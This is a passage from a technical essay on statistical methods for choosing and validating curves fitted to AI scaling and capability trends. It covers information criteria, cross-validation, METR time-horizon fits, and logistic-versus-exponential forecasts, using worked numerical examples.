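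A broken power law had the lowest AICc. Its exponent rose from 0.15–0.18 below the break to 0.38–0.42 above it, so ten times as much data cuts the loss by roughly 30% below the break and about 60% above it.

AICc could select a broken law with seven points because this formula fixes the sharpness of the bend in advance. It has only three constants, the same number as the power law with a floor, so AICc ranked those two by misfit alone. The other broken law had a fourth constant, a free amplitude, and to rank first it would have needed to cut the squared misfit by a further 86%, or by 99.8% if k includes the noise variance.

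Without an amplitude, the formula forces the loss at the break to be between 0.83 and 0.87 for the fitted exponents, so the break's position depends partly on the units of the loss. The steepening is large enough that it is probably real, but only two or three of the seven points lie beyond the break. Großmann and colleagues used all seven points to choose the curve, so they had no larger training sets left to test its forecast.

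(Their paper prints the AIC formula with a minus sign before the misfit term. That version would always favour the plain power law, which is a special case of the other three curves and so can never fit better than they do. The sign must be a misprint.)

When Großmann and colleagues varied network size but kept the training set at 20,000 materials, the power law with a floor had the lowest AICc. They later varied both together and no longer needed a floor, because the new formula already allowed for one limiting the other. The original floor therefore reflected how much a network could learn from 20,000 materials, not a limit on the task itself, which could not have been determined from the AICc values.

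### Predicting points left out of the fit

Cross-validation measures prediction error directly. The analyst removes some of the data, fits each curve to the rest, and scores its predictions for the removed points. Leave-one-out cross-validation removes each point in turn, while five-fold cross-validation divides the data into five groups and removes each group in turn. The analyst doesn't need a penalty formula, because a curve with too many constants will predict the removed points badly.

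Bayesian analysts often use a version called ELPD-LOO, the expected log predictive density estimated by leave-one-out:

ELPD-LOO = Σ ln p(yᵢ | all the other points)

Here p is the probability density that the fitted curve gives to the removed value yᵢ, averaged over all the plausible values of the constants. A higher score is better. The score depends on how confident a prediction is as well as where it is centred. For example, if two curves both miss a horizon by one doubling, a prediction with a standard deviation of one doubling contributes −1.4 to its curve's total, while one with a standard deviation of a quarter of a doubling contributes −7.5. If both predictions had been perfectly centred, they would have contributed −0.9 and 0.5 respectively, so the more confident one would have scored only a little higher.

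Removing points at random mainly tests interpolation, because out of 12 AI models in date order, 10 have a neighbour on each side. In the earlier example with a truly straight trend, when one of the two middle points is removed and predicted from the other 11, the cubic's typical error is only 7% larger than the line's, because nearby points constrain both curves. Six steps past the last point, where there are no nearby points, the cubic's forecast has 12 times the line's standard error. A leave-one-out score includes the two end points but averages them with the other ten.

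Forward validation suits extrapolation better. The analyst fits each curve to the smaller or earlier results and scores it on the larger or later ones, as in the comparisons between scaling curves. But fitting to eight of 12 points leaves less data for estimating the constants, so a curve that would do well with all 12 may score poorly. The test also can't show how a curve performs beyond the available data. And the four successive AI models held out for scoring represent only one episode of progress. If developers happened to speed up during it, a curve that bends upwards will score well whether or not the acceleration continues.

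In *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets*, Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues (2025) studied AI models that learn to match images with text. They chose a shifted power law for the error rate because it is always positive, always falls with compute, approaches a floor, and levels off near chance at small scales. They then used forward validation to check the curve, fitting it to results below a compute threshold and measuring its squared error above the threshold. Raising the threshold, so that the fit included larger models, reduced the error on the remaining points.

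Nezhurina and colleagues also used the curve to predict that a larger model would reach 82.0% accuracy, with a 95% interval from 81.5% to 82.6%, but the model they trained reached 80.3%. They plausibly suggest that repeated data caused the shortfall, since this model saw 12.8 billion examples drawn from 1.4 billion image–text pairs, while the models used for fitting had seen at most about 3 billion examples. The interval reflected only the uncertainty in the curve's constants, and the forward test couldn't reveal such a problem because the held-out models, like those used for fitting, had repeated little data.

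### Rules for the number of breaks

For broken power laws, the main decision about complexity is how many breaks to allow. In a 2022 paper, Caballero and colleagues suggested choosing the number by forward validation. The analyst sets aside the last few points (those at the largest scales), fits curves with different numbers of breaks to the rest, and keeps the number that gives the lowest error on the points set aside. The paper doesn't specify how many points to set aside.

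An analyst can use the same method to decide how much old data to discard. If a trend has a very sharp break followed by a gentle one, the points before the sharp break may be useless for forecasting. The analyst can drop them and fit a curve with one break instead of two, choosing the cut-off by validation error. But dropping points isn't always wise. In some of the examples, only one point lay beyond the last break. A single point can't determine a slope, so the accurate forecasts must have also relied on earlier points.

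When several inputs vary at once, "largest" needs a definition. The rule in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, by Caballero and colleagues, works as follows:

1. Keep the final test points, at the largest scales, out of the whole procedure.
2. Split the remaining points into a training set and a validation set, so that no training point is larger than any validation point in every input at once.
3. Fit the curve to the training set for each candidate number of breaks n. Do the same for S, the number of terms for settings such as the learning rate that harm performance when they are too high, and for λ, the weight of a penalty on large exponents.
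4. Keep the combination of n, S and λ with the lowest validation error.
5. Return the validation points to the training set for the final fit.

The penalty on large exponents is a form of regularisation, which limits a curve's flexibility by discouraging extreme values of its constants. The analyst can do this without removing a constant from the curve.

Caballero and colleagues start each fit from 20 random sets of constants and choose between them by training error, because the aim at this stage is to find the best fit for a given curve. They use validation error only to choose n, S and λ. The final test points matter because the lowest of many validation errors is partly luck.

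With a single input, the 2026 and 2022 rules for splitting the points both require the validation set to be the largest points. With two inputs, an analyst can follow the 2026 rule and still be testing interpolation. Suppose a validation point has 1 billion parameters and 10 billion training tokens. The training set can't contain a model with 2 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, but it may contain one with 2 billion and 5 billion, and another with 0.5 billion and 20 billion. On logarithmic axes, the validation point lies halfway between those two. Holding out points that are larger in every input than anything in the training set would avoid this, but the most expensive runs then couldn't be used to fit the curve.

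### Sharing one slope between AI models

The same choice arises in the first of METR's two fits, which produces the time horizons. Fitting 20 AI models takes 40 constants if each model has its own horizon h and slope β, but only 21 if they all share one slope.

In March 2026 METR published a note by Alexander Barry that tested this and other changes to the curve. The note also explained a mistake that METR had just corrected. METR's software had been maximising 10 times the log-likelihood minus β², a penalty that pulled every slope towards zero and made the curves too shallow. A shallower curve raises the 50% horizon of a strong AI model, lowers that of a weak one, and generally lowers 80% horizons. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent AI models by up to 20%.

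Barry thought it sensible to pull the slopes towards their average, but saw no good reason to pull them towards zero. Predictions for unseen tasks improved as he pulled the slopes closer to their average, and were still improving when all the slopes were practically equal. He therefore added a curve with one shared slope to the comparison.

The other candidates included curves with a small chance of failure on even the easiest tasks, curves with different S-shapes, and flexible methods that follow the data without a fixed formula. To score them, Barry removed each AI model's results on one family of related tasks at a time, fitted the curve to that model's other results, and predicted the missing ones. He removed whole families so that no near-copy of a test task stayed in the data used for fitting.

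The shared slope had the lowest error on both measures he used, squared error and log-likelihood. Several other curves, including METR's corrected original, did nearly as well. Separate slopes can never fit the existing data worse than a shared one, so their poorer predictions suggest that the differences between slopes were mostly noise.

The choice of curve matters most for the strongest AI models, whose horizons are close to the length of the longest tasks. METR's figures imply that Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of a little over 8 hours with the shared slope and 12 hours with its own slope. Across all reasonable curves, its 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. Most of the alternative curves gave recent AI models shorter 50% horizons, but these were still within the original 95% intervals.

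One of Barry's tests shows how a curve of the wrong shape can distort the result. METR's curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so an occasional failure on one forces the whole curve to be shallower. Barry edited Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Its record was now strictly better, but the resulting steeper curve lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, while almost doubling its 80% horizon to more than 2 hours.

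### A shared curve with a flat stretch

A shared slope still assumes that every doubling of task length makes a task harder for AI models by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption in October 2026. Their simpler version replaces log t with a flexible function f that all AI models share:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = αⱼ − β·f(log₂ t)

Here αⱼ measures the ability of AI model j, β is the shared slope, and p and t mean the same as in METR's formula. The function f is a spline, a curve made of cubic pieces joined smoothly. It can never decrease, so longer tasks can't become easier on average. A second version also gives each task its own difficulty and allows for similarities within task families.

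Nguyen and Fithian applied five-fold cross-validation to METR's results for 26 AI models, leaving out whole task families as Barry had. They scored the predictions in 12 ways, combining four measures of error with three ways of weighting the tasks. The shared straight-line slope beat METR's separate slopes on 11 of the 12 scores, which supports Barry's result. Both new versions beat the shared straight line on all 12.

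That is less decisive than it sounds, because the 12 scores come from the same data and tend to move together. For most individual AI models, the 95% interval for the improvement includes zero, so the evidence comes from pooling the AI models. The gains are concentrated among AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

The gains there arise because the fitted f is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so within that range a task's length is a poor guide to how hard it is for AI models. Outside the range, f is close to a straight line. An AI model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both steps are tenfold and look the same on METR's chart.

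METR had also tried splines in March, but they did no better than the shared slope. Barry gave each AI model its own spline, while Nguyen and Fithian used a single spline for all of them, so every AI model's results helped determine its shape. Adding constants improved the predictions when there was enough data to estimate each one.

The new curve doesn't overturn METR's trend. The abilities αⱼ that Nguyen and Fithian plotted on a suitably rescaled axis matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), so METR's straight-line method seems to rank and space the AI models well. Its weak step is converting abilities into minutes, particularly in the flat stretch.

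Both comparisons tested predictions for new families of tasks within the existing range of lengths. They didn't test forecasts for later AI models or for tasks longer than 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that f will stay straight there.

### Correlated errors, few tasks and missing curves

Information criteria depend on the number of independent observations. If METR's eight or so runs of an AI model on each task all had the same outcome, treating them as independent would multiply every difference in log-likelihood by about eight and leave the penalty unchanged. An extra constant would then seem justified with about an eighth of the evidence it needs.

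Real runs come close to this. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of runs were all passes or all failures. They would have expected about 60% if the runs were independent and followed METR's shared-slope curve. Their second version includes a constant for the correlation between runs, which gives less weight to repeated runs.

Errors can also be correlated between AI models. If a benchmark's tasks at one level of difficulty are unusually easy, every AI model that reaches this level will score too well, and the trend will have a bump. An analyst who treats the errors as independent may add two constants to the curve to fit the bump.

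A handful of tasks can matter as much as the choice of curve. When Barry excluded the tasks METR had made public, about 15% of the total, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to just over 7. The drop came almost entirely from a few research-engineering tasks where the model had done very well. METR considers task selection a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve.

Some of the apparent disagreement between curves may also come from errors in the task lengths, which are plotted on the horizontal axis. Barry estimated that 80% of individual completion times fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length. To gauge the effect, he added artificial noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The correction lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon to between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes on four curves, which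 had disagreed much more before. Barry stresses that the size of the effect is very uncertain, since noise of that amount sometimes made no difference and sometimes more than doubled the horizon.

These scores only rank the curves on the analyst's list, so one will come first even if none has the right shape. This is especially risky when a trend has a break that the data don't reach. In an experiment on four-digit addition by Caballero and colleagues, the error began to fall much faster at around 415 training examples. They could forecast the later results only when the fit included training sets of at least 720 examples. Even with noise-free simulated data, they needed points up to 415, almost exactly where the break was.

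## When several curves fit the same data equally well

Two curves often fit past AI results almost equally well but give very different forecasts, because they differ most at horizons or scales that no AI model has reached yet.

### How long a logistic curve passes for an exponential

Far below its ceiling L, a logistic curve y is practically the same as the exponential E = L·e^(k(t − t₀)). Dividing one by the other gives

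y/E = 1/(1 + e^(k(t − t₀))) = 1 − y/L

The logistic curve therefore falls short of its own early exponential by exactly the fraction of the ceiling that it has reached.

| Share of ceiling reached | Shortfall | Exponential too high by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1.1 |
| 25% | 25% | 1.3 |
| 50% (inflection point) | 50% | 2 |
| 75% | 75% | 4 |
| 90% | 90% | 10 |

METR's 95% intervals for a single AI model's time horizon often extend a factor of two or more in each direction, so one measured horizon is unlikely to reveal the bend before the inflection point.

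A series of horizons contains more information than a single one, but the analyst doesn't know the early exponential and has to fit a line to all the points, including those where growth has already slowed. These slower points flatten the line, so they fall less far below it than they would below the early exponential. Suppose the horizons of 12 AI models, released six months apart, lie exactly on a logistic curve with a ceiling of 16 hours. The early doubling time is six months, and the last model is at the inflection point, with a horizon of 8 hours. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the horizons has an R² of 0.997. The last point is 26% below the line, and all the others are within about 15% of it. Two years after the last model, the logistic curve gives a horizon of 15 hours and the line gives 143.

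Estimating the ceiling is even harder. If a measured value y on a logistic curve falls below the early exponential by a fraction s, the ceiling is L = y/s, so a small error in s can change the estimate greatly. Suppose the exponential predicts 5 hours for the newest AI model. If the evaluator measures 4.5 hours, the shortfall is 10% and the estimated ceiling is 45 hours. A measurement of 4 hours would put the ceiling at 20 hours, 4.75 hours would put it at 95, and 5 hours or more would imply no ceiling. METR gives this instability as a reason for not fitting a logistic curve to its own data.

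### Near-equal fits of a single formula

Near-ties also occur after the analyst has chosen a formula. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) studies the usual formula for a language model's loss, a five-constant sum of power laws in the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. Researchers mostly fit it with Chinchilla Approach 3, a procedure named after the DeepMind model whose developers introduced it. A computer starts from a grid of guesses for the constants, adjusts each guess until the misfit stops falling, and keeps the best result. The misfit is a Huber loss on the logarithms, which squares small misses but counts larger ones only in proportion to their size, so a single odd training run has limited influence.

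This procedure can miss the best fit, because each search may stop at a point that is better than nearby points but not the best overall. It also returns a single curve, so the analyst doesn't find out whether very different constants would have fitted almost as well.

Mlodozeniec and Frei showed how large the problem can be by fitting a power law with a floor to ten artificial results, generated over a 10,000-fold range of compute with 2% noise. Two of the fits had errors within 0.12% of each other, and both were within 1% of the lowest possible error. Extrapolated to 300 times the largest compute in the data, the two curves differed by a factor of 74.6 in the compute needed to reach the same loss.

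The predicted losses differ much less, ranging from 0.12 to 0.24 at that scale across all fits within 1% of the minimum. But the curves are nearly flat there, so a modest difference in loss corresponds to an enormous difference in compute.

Mlodozeniec and Frei designed this example to be ambiguous. The true curve joins two power laws, with exponents of 0.47 and 0.33, which a single power law with a floor can't reproduce. Their formula for the true curve gives a loss of 0.045 at the forecast point, far below the range of near-equal fits. The misfit they report implies that the best fit misses the points by about 6% on average, roughly three times the noise, so an analyst who knew the noise level could have seen that the fitted formula was wrong. The spread of near-equal fits doesn't show this error, because all of them use the same formula.

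Mlodozeniec and Frei also examined four published collections of 81 to 149 training runs each, including those for Chinchilla and Meta's Llama 3. For each collection, they ran the standard procedure, then searched for the highest and lowest forecasts among all curves that fitted the data at least as well as the curve it produced. At 300 times the largest training compute, these two forecasts differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss.

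These ranges aren't comparable with the 74.6, because the cut-off was looser. The standard procedure's misfits were between 2% and 180% above the minimum, so some of the curves that Mlodozeniec and Frei accepted fit much worse than the best one. If the misfit were a sum of squares, a 2% excess on 123 training runs would raise AIC by about 2.4, which is weak evidence against a curve. A 180% excess would raise it by about 127, which would rule the curve out. A better search would therefore narrow the ranges. More starting points usually help, but on the Llama 3 data the procedure found a better fit from 32 starting points than from 3,125. But Mlodozeniec and Frei also used a local search to find the extreme forecasts, so they may have missed wider ones.

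### Bounding every near-equal fit

Mlodozeniec and Frei propose replacing the grid of guesses with a method that can rule out whole regions of constants at once. It is called branch and bound. For one input, they rewrite the power law with a floor as

y = c + q·r^s, where s = ln(x/x_min)

Here x_min is the smallest scale in the data, c is the floor, q is the height above the floor at x_min, and r = e^(−b). In this form, raising c, q or r never lowers the prediction at any data point. Suppose the analyst allows each constant a range of values, and call the three ranges together a "box". The box's lowest prediction at each data point comes from setting all three constants to their lowest values, and its highest from setting all three to their highest.

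For example, let c lie between 1.0 and 1.2, q between 2 and 3, and r between 0.5 and 0.6. At s = 1, every curve in the box predicts a loss between 1.0 + 2 × 0.5 = 2.0 and 1.2 + 3 × 0.6 = 3.0. If the measured loss is 3.3, all of these curves are at least 0.3 too low. Combining such unavoidable misses over all the data points gives a misfit that no curve in the box can beat. To find the highest forecast among the near-equal fits, the computer proceeds as follows:

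1. Find the lowest possible misfit to within a small tolerance, and set a cut-off, such as 1% above it.
2. Start with one box that covers all the constants under consideration.
3. Take the box with the highest possible forecast and cut it in half.
4. Discard either half if even its unavoidable misfit is above the cut-off.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until every curve in the box with the highest possible forecast meets the cut-off, give or take the tolerance.

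The same search, run to minimize the forecast instead of maximizing it, finds the lowest forecast. Any curve that uses this formula, meets the cut-off and has its constants in the starting box is guaranteed to give a forecast between the lowest and the highest.

Computing each end of the range took less than a minute with three constants. The worst-case amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of constants, and five constants with a tight cut-off required too much, so Mlodozeniec and Frei used a local search on the published data.

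The range isn't a confidence interval, because it has no probability attached, and it widens if the analyst chooses a looser cut-off. It also treats the measured losses as exact, but each one comes from a single training run, and repeating the runs with different random seeds would shift the whole range.

### Averaging over the curves

A Bayesian analyst can attach probabilities by treating the choice of curve as one more unknown. They give each curve i a prior probability pᵢ and calculate mᵢ, the probability of the data under that curve, averaged over all plausible values of its constants. The weight of the curve is then

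wᵢ = pᵢ·mᵢ / Σ pⱼ·mⱼ

and the forecast is a mixture of all the curves' forecasts in these proportions. With enough data, mᵢ is roughly proportional to e^(−BICᵢ/2). If two curves start with equal probabilities and their BICs differ by 2, their weights are 73% and 27%. A difference of 10 would make them 99.3% and 0.7%.

A curve's weight falls gradually as its fit worsens, so the analyst doesn't need a cut-off. But the average can mislead. If the line in the earlier example has a weight of 73% and the logistic curve 27%, the average forecast after two years is about 109 hours, although the line predicts 143 and the logistic curve 15. Reporting both outcomes with their weights is more informative than reporting only the average.

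The result also depends on the prior for the constants. Suppose the analyst treats ceilings from 10 hours to 10 million hours as equally likely on a logarithmic scale. Most of these ceilings are so far above the data that the logistic curve behaves like an exponential, so the analyst has included a plateau but given very little weight to one in the near future. Curves that the analyst left out get no weight. If the data can't distinguish between the included curves, their weights stay close to the prior probabilities, and the forecast mostly reflects what the analyst believed beforehand.

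### The case for an exponential

One such dispute is whether METR's time horizons follow an exponential or a sigmoid. Kwa and colleagues defended their exponential mainly for its fit and simplicity. A straight line through the logarithms of the time horizons had an R² of at least 0.96 in every version of their analysis, while linear growth and a hyperbola (which reaches infinity on a fixed date) fitted poorly. The exponential has only two constants, and with 12 frontier AI models to fit, they expected any curve with more to overfit and forecast worse.

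They considered a logistic curve but pointed out that its early part looks very similar to an exponential. They thought it essentially impossible to predict whether or when the trend would plateau if it showed no sign of levelling off. They had a similar objection to a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising. It includes the ordinary exponential as a special case, so it can always fit at least as well.

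The high R² is good evidence against linear growth but hardly any against a logistic curve, since the example above reached 0.997 when it was already halfway to its ceiling. The exponential is a reasonable default because it has few constants, but that isn't evidence about whether a ceiling exists. Kwa and colleagues' argument therefore supports using the exponential to summarize past results and make a simple forecast, but it doesn't rule out a later plateau.

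A logistic curve with a high enough ceiling fits the data as well as any exponential. Its weakness is that the data don't determine the ceiling. On its tracker, METR calls the logistic curve a poor fit because growth hasn't slowed, which overstates the case.

### A sigmoid fitted in minutes

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that the same data support a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They took METR's horizons for 15 frontier AI models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted

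h = γ·σ(δ₁·d + δ₂)

where h is the horizon, d is the release date and γ is the ceiling. The best fit had its inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. They contrasted this with an inflection point far in the future, which they attributed to METR's paper. In its current version, the paper's discussion of alternative curves gives no such date and says only that the data can't show when a plateau will come.

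The early inflection date depends heavily on how Ge and colleagues measured error. METR minimised squared errors in the logarithm of the horizon, whereas Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the horizon itself. They don't state the unit, but the size of their errors only makes sense in minutes. The table shows how much two errors count on each scale.

| Miss | Squared error in minutes | Squared error in logarithms |
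|---|---|---|
| GPT-2: 20 seconds instead of 2 | 0.09 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5: 151 minutes instead of 137 | 196 | 0.0095 |

Fitting in minutes counts the 10% miss on GPT-5 about 2,000 times as much as the tenfold miss on GPT-2, while fitting in logarithms counts the tenfold miss about 560 times as much as the 10% miss. Logarithms suit METR's errors better because those errors are closer to a constant ratio, such as a factor of two each way for both weak and strong AI models. Fitting in minutes would make sense if every horizon were uncertain by about the same number of minutes.

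### The ceiling that the sigmoid implies

Ge and colleagues don't report the ceiling of their curve, but readers can estimate it because a logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. METR put OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, at 110 minutes and GPT-5, released in August, at 137 minutes. A curve that passes close to both would be at roughly two hours on 6 June, the inflection point, so its ceiling would be about four hours.

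The reported errors also limit how high the fitted curve can be. The mean squared error was 27.37 over 15 AI models, so the squared errors sum to about 411, and no single error can exceed √411, or about 20 minutes. The curve was therefore no higher than 157 minutes when GPT-5 came out, and its ceiling is below 5¼ hours.

The same figures show how little the early AI models influenced the fit. A sigmoid with a four-hour ceiling and the published inflection date that passes through Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 29 minutes in October 2024 gives GPT-4 a horizon of about 12 seconds and GPT-2 less than a ten-thousandth of a second. METR measured about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 2 seconds for GPT-2. Both errors are small in minutes, but on a logarithmic axis the curve is too low by more than 4 doublings for GPT-4 and about 16 for GPT-2. The curve mainly describes progress from late 2024 to late 2025.

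METR's time horizons have doubled faster since 2024 than before. A sigmoid fitted to their logarithms couldn't show this speed-up, because the doubling time of a logistic curve can only get longer.

The fairest test against later AI models uses the same set of tasks, on which METR measured Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes. Ge and colleagues didn't include this result, although METR published it in December 2025, seven weeks before the date on their preprint. The estimate is above a four-hour ceiling, but its 95% interval starts at 1 hour 49 minutes, so it doesn't contradict the sigmoid.

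METR's newer set of tasks provides stronger evidence, with Claude Opus 4.6 reaching a horizon of 12 hours (interval 5 to 66 hours). Changing the tasks also shifted horizons, but even if it had raised them all by half, the ceiling would still be below 8 hours. This result isn't decisive by itself, because some reasonable changes to METR's method put the same model at only 7 to 9 hours.

The horizon of about 40 hours reported for GPT-6 Astra is roughly ten times the ceiling implied by the curve that Ge and colleagues fitted. Even allowing for wide margins of error and another change of tasks, that ceiling was too low.

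A slow exponential also did badly over the first few months. A horizon that started at o3's 110 minutes and doubled every 207 days would have reached about 5 hours by February 2026, less than half of what METR measured for Claude Opus 4.6.

The failure of one ceiling doesn't rule out sigmoids in general. A sigmoid refitted with a ceiling of several hundred hours follows the data as closely as an exponential does. Ge and colleagues said they were trying to show that exponential forecasts were fragile, not to make a rigorous forecast, and they considered continued exponential growth plausible too. Their own result supports the claim of fragility, since changing the error measure was enough to turn a steadily rising curve into one that was about to flatten.

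### Why their errors aren't comparable

Ge and colleagues published the errors of five curves, three of which split progress into general and reasoning capabilities. The table also gives the purpose of each fit.

| Curve | Mean squared error in minutes | Aim of the fit |
|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27 | Smallest squared error in minutes |
| Two-part sigmoid | 204 | Most probable passes and failures |
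| METR's exponential | 340 | Smallest squared error in logarithms |
| Two-part spline | 512 | Most probable passes and failures |
| Two-part exponential | 2,875 | Most probable passes and failures |

Only the single sigmoid was fitted by minimising the quantity in the middle column, so its low score is partly a result of the scoring. Ge and colleagues call the comparison unfair for this reason. They also note that they scored every curve on the data used to fit it, and that their own curves had more constants.

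A like-for-like comparison would include an exponential fitted to minimize error in minutes. Its error couldn't be higher than 340, because METR's exponential is one of the possible fits. It also couldn't be lower than the best sigmoid's, because a sigmoid with a very high ceiling can match any exponential. The sigmoid's error was therefore bound to be at least as low as that of METR's exponential, and the table doesn't show how much lower it would be than that of an exponential fitted the same way. The table also omits the sigmoid's error in logarithms, which would be equally useful to know and very large because of GPT-2 and GPT-4.

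### Four trajectories with similar scores

In February 2026, an independent analyst published a Bayesian reanalysis that avoided this mismatch by fitting every trajectory the same way, directly to METR's passes and failures. Each task had a difficulty that depended on its length and a random component, and each AI model had an ability that followed a trend over time but could depart from it. The four candidate trends were a straight line (exponential growth in the horizon), a quadratic, a power law and a curve that levels off. The fitted quadratic and power law both grew faster than exponentially.

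On data up to GPT-5.2, the leave-one-out scores (ELPD-LOO) of the four curves differed by at most about 6 points, and the average squared error of the predicted probabilities was 0.067 for each curve. But their forecasts were very different. The levelling-off curve almost never reached a horizon of one month, while the other three will eventually pass any horizon.

A METR researcher objected that the results from 2019 onwards would probably count against some of these curves. The analyst then added the earlier AI models, and the largest gap fell to about 3 points. But the trend now had a visible kink that none of the four smooth curves fit well.

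This near-tie needs caution for two reasons. First, a 6-point gap in ELPD-LOO counts as a tie only if the uncertainty in the gap is large. If the analyst turned the scores directly into weights, the gap would mean odds of e⁶, or about 400 to 1. Second, the test was not very sensitive to the shape of the trend. Removing one result leaves many others for the same AI model, and these determine its ability almost regardless of the trend, so all four scores would be similar even if one trend matched the release dates badly. Forward validation, with the newest AI models held out, would be a stricter test.

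Even so, the exercise shows how much the forecast depends on the prior. The analyst estimated when AI models would complete 125-year tasks with an 80% success rate. With equal weight on the two faster-than-exponential curves and none on the others, the average date was April 2031. The straight line gave a date about 1.7 years later. Under the levelling-off curve, AI models would almost certainly never reach that level.

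Changing the definition of success had less effect on the date than might be expected. Tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty for AI models, and one standard deviation of this variation is equivalent to making a task 4.7 times as long. An AI model's 80% horizon is therefore about ten times as long on tasks of average difficulty as on tasks chosen at random. Yet using tasks of average difficulty brought the 125-year date forward by only about ten months, to June 2030, because it raises the whole trend by a constant factor, which exponential growth soon makes up. Changing the shape of the curve, by contrast, has a larger effect the further ahead the forecast goes.

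### The data window as a choice of curve

Forecasters who agree on an exponential still have to decide which years of data to include. At first, Kwa and colleagues could measure only AI models from 2023 onwards, and the trend was so sensitive to the choice of years that they didn't consider any extrapolation from it robust. They then wrote 66 tasks that take people 1 to 30 seconds, which let them add GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and extend the trend back to 2019.

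In January 2026, METR published new doubling times of 89 days for AI models released since 2024 and about 196 days for the whole series since 2019. The table applies these and the earlier figures to a 12-hour horizon.

| Data used | Doubling time | Horizon after one year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 207 days | 41 hours |
| 2023–2025, without the shortest tasks | 172 days | 52 hours |
| 2024 only | about 3 months | about 190 hours |
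| Since 2019 (January 2026) | 196 days | 44 hours |
| Since 2024 (January 2026) | 89 days | 206 hours |

METR's correction of March 2026 would lengthen the 89 days by only a few days.

Each of these fits has two constants, but a line that starts in 2024 is the last part of a broken line. The analyst has assumed that the trend changed around then and has discarded the earlier years. If they chose 2024 after looking at the chart, the date is also a fitted constant, but no information criterion will penalise it because it doesn't appear in the formula. An analyst who fits one line to all the data assumes instead that the growth rate has been the same since 2019 and that recent departures from it are noise.

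Kwa and colleagues didn't consider the question settled in 2025. The difference between 207 and 172 days was within the margin of error, but o3 was further above the long-run trend than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006). They suggested formally testing for a change in slope if the faster growth continued.

Fitting in minutes has a similar effect to using a short window. Ge and colleagues kept all 15 AI models but squared the errors in minutes, which gave the early models almost no weight. Emphasising the most recent results can therefore produce either a sigmoid that levels off or an exponential that doubles every 89 days, faster than the long-run trend.

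The choice of test can also change the slope. Using the same method, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for AI models from 2024. They suspected that the benchmark's time estimates caused the difference. Its annotators had labeled many problems as taking under 15 minutes, which Kwa and colleagues converted to 3.9 minutes each. When they timed people on four of these problems, the times ranged from 8 to 84 minutes and averaged about 33. Weaker AI models mostly solve the easy problems, so underestimating how long those take makes the weaker models' horizons too short and the rise to later models too steep.

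## Rules that stop at the first lack of improvement

People choosing among many curves, or running a long and expensive series of experiments, often go one step at a time and stop at the first step that brings no improvement. Analysts use this first-failure rule when they add constants or breaks to a curve one at a time until one doesn't help. Developers and forecasters use it when they end a training run, or declare a trend over, because the latest score is no better than the one before.

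If e₀, e₁, e₂ and so on are the errors after each step, the rule stops at the first k for which

eₖ₊₁ ≥ eₖ

and keeps the result of step k. That result is the best one available only if every later error is at least as high as eₖ. The rule therefore assumes that once a step fails to help, no later step will. The assumption holds when the error falls to a single lowest point and then rises. But an analyst who stops at the first failure never collects the results that would test it.

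### Adding one term at a time

A five-point example shows how the rule fails. Suppose y = x², measured without error at x = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, so the values are 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4. The analyst first fits a constant. The best constant is the average, 2, which leaves residuals of 2, −1, −2, −1 and 2. Their squares sum to 14.

Next the analyst tries a sloped line. The values fall on the left exactly as much as they rise on the right, so the best slope is zero and the squared misfit is still 14. An information criterion would rank the line below the constant, because the line has an extra parameter and fits no better. Under a first-failure rule, the analyst stops here and reports that y doesn't depend on x, even though adding the next term, x², would have reduced the misfit to zero.

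Allowing one failure would fix this example, but some data require allowing more than one. For the values 3, −7, 1, 6, 1, −7 and 3 at x = −3 to 3, a constant, a line, a parabola and a cubic all have a squared misfit of 154. A fourth-degree polynomial fits all seven points exactly with only five coefficients, but to find it the analyst would have to continue through three steps that bring no improvement.

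### One break can be worse than none

The same thing can happen with breaks. A trend that improves, worsens and improves again changes direction twice, so it needs two breaks. Suppose a benchmark score is 10, 20, 30, 40, 35, 30, 25, 35 and 45 at steps 0 to 8, then 55 and 65 at steps 9 and 10. An analyst fits straight segments, joined end to end, to the first nine scores and holds out the last two for forward validation.

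| Breaks | Squared misfit, steps 0–8 | Forecast for step 9 | Forecast for step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 446 | 44 | 47 |
| 1 | 244 | 37 | 38 |
| 2 | 0 | 55 | 65 |

The curve with one break fits the first nine scores better than the straight line, but its forecasts are worse. It rises steeply until step 2.3 and then stays almost flat, because a single segment has to cover both the fall and the recovery. An analyst who adds breaks until the validation error stops falling will reject the first break and keep the straight line without trying a second break. If they judge by the misfit alone and stop at one break, they will forecast a plateau for a score that is rising by 10 points a step.

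Scoring fits with every number of breaks up to a limit and then choosing the best avoids the problem. Caballero and colleagues recommend validation rules of this kind for broken power laws. Fitting a few more curves takes seconds or minutes. The limit still matters, because the lowest of many validation errors may be low by luck.

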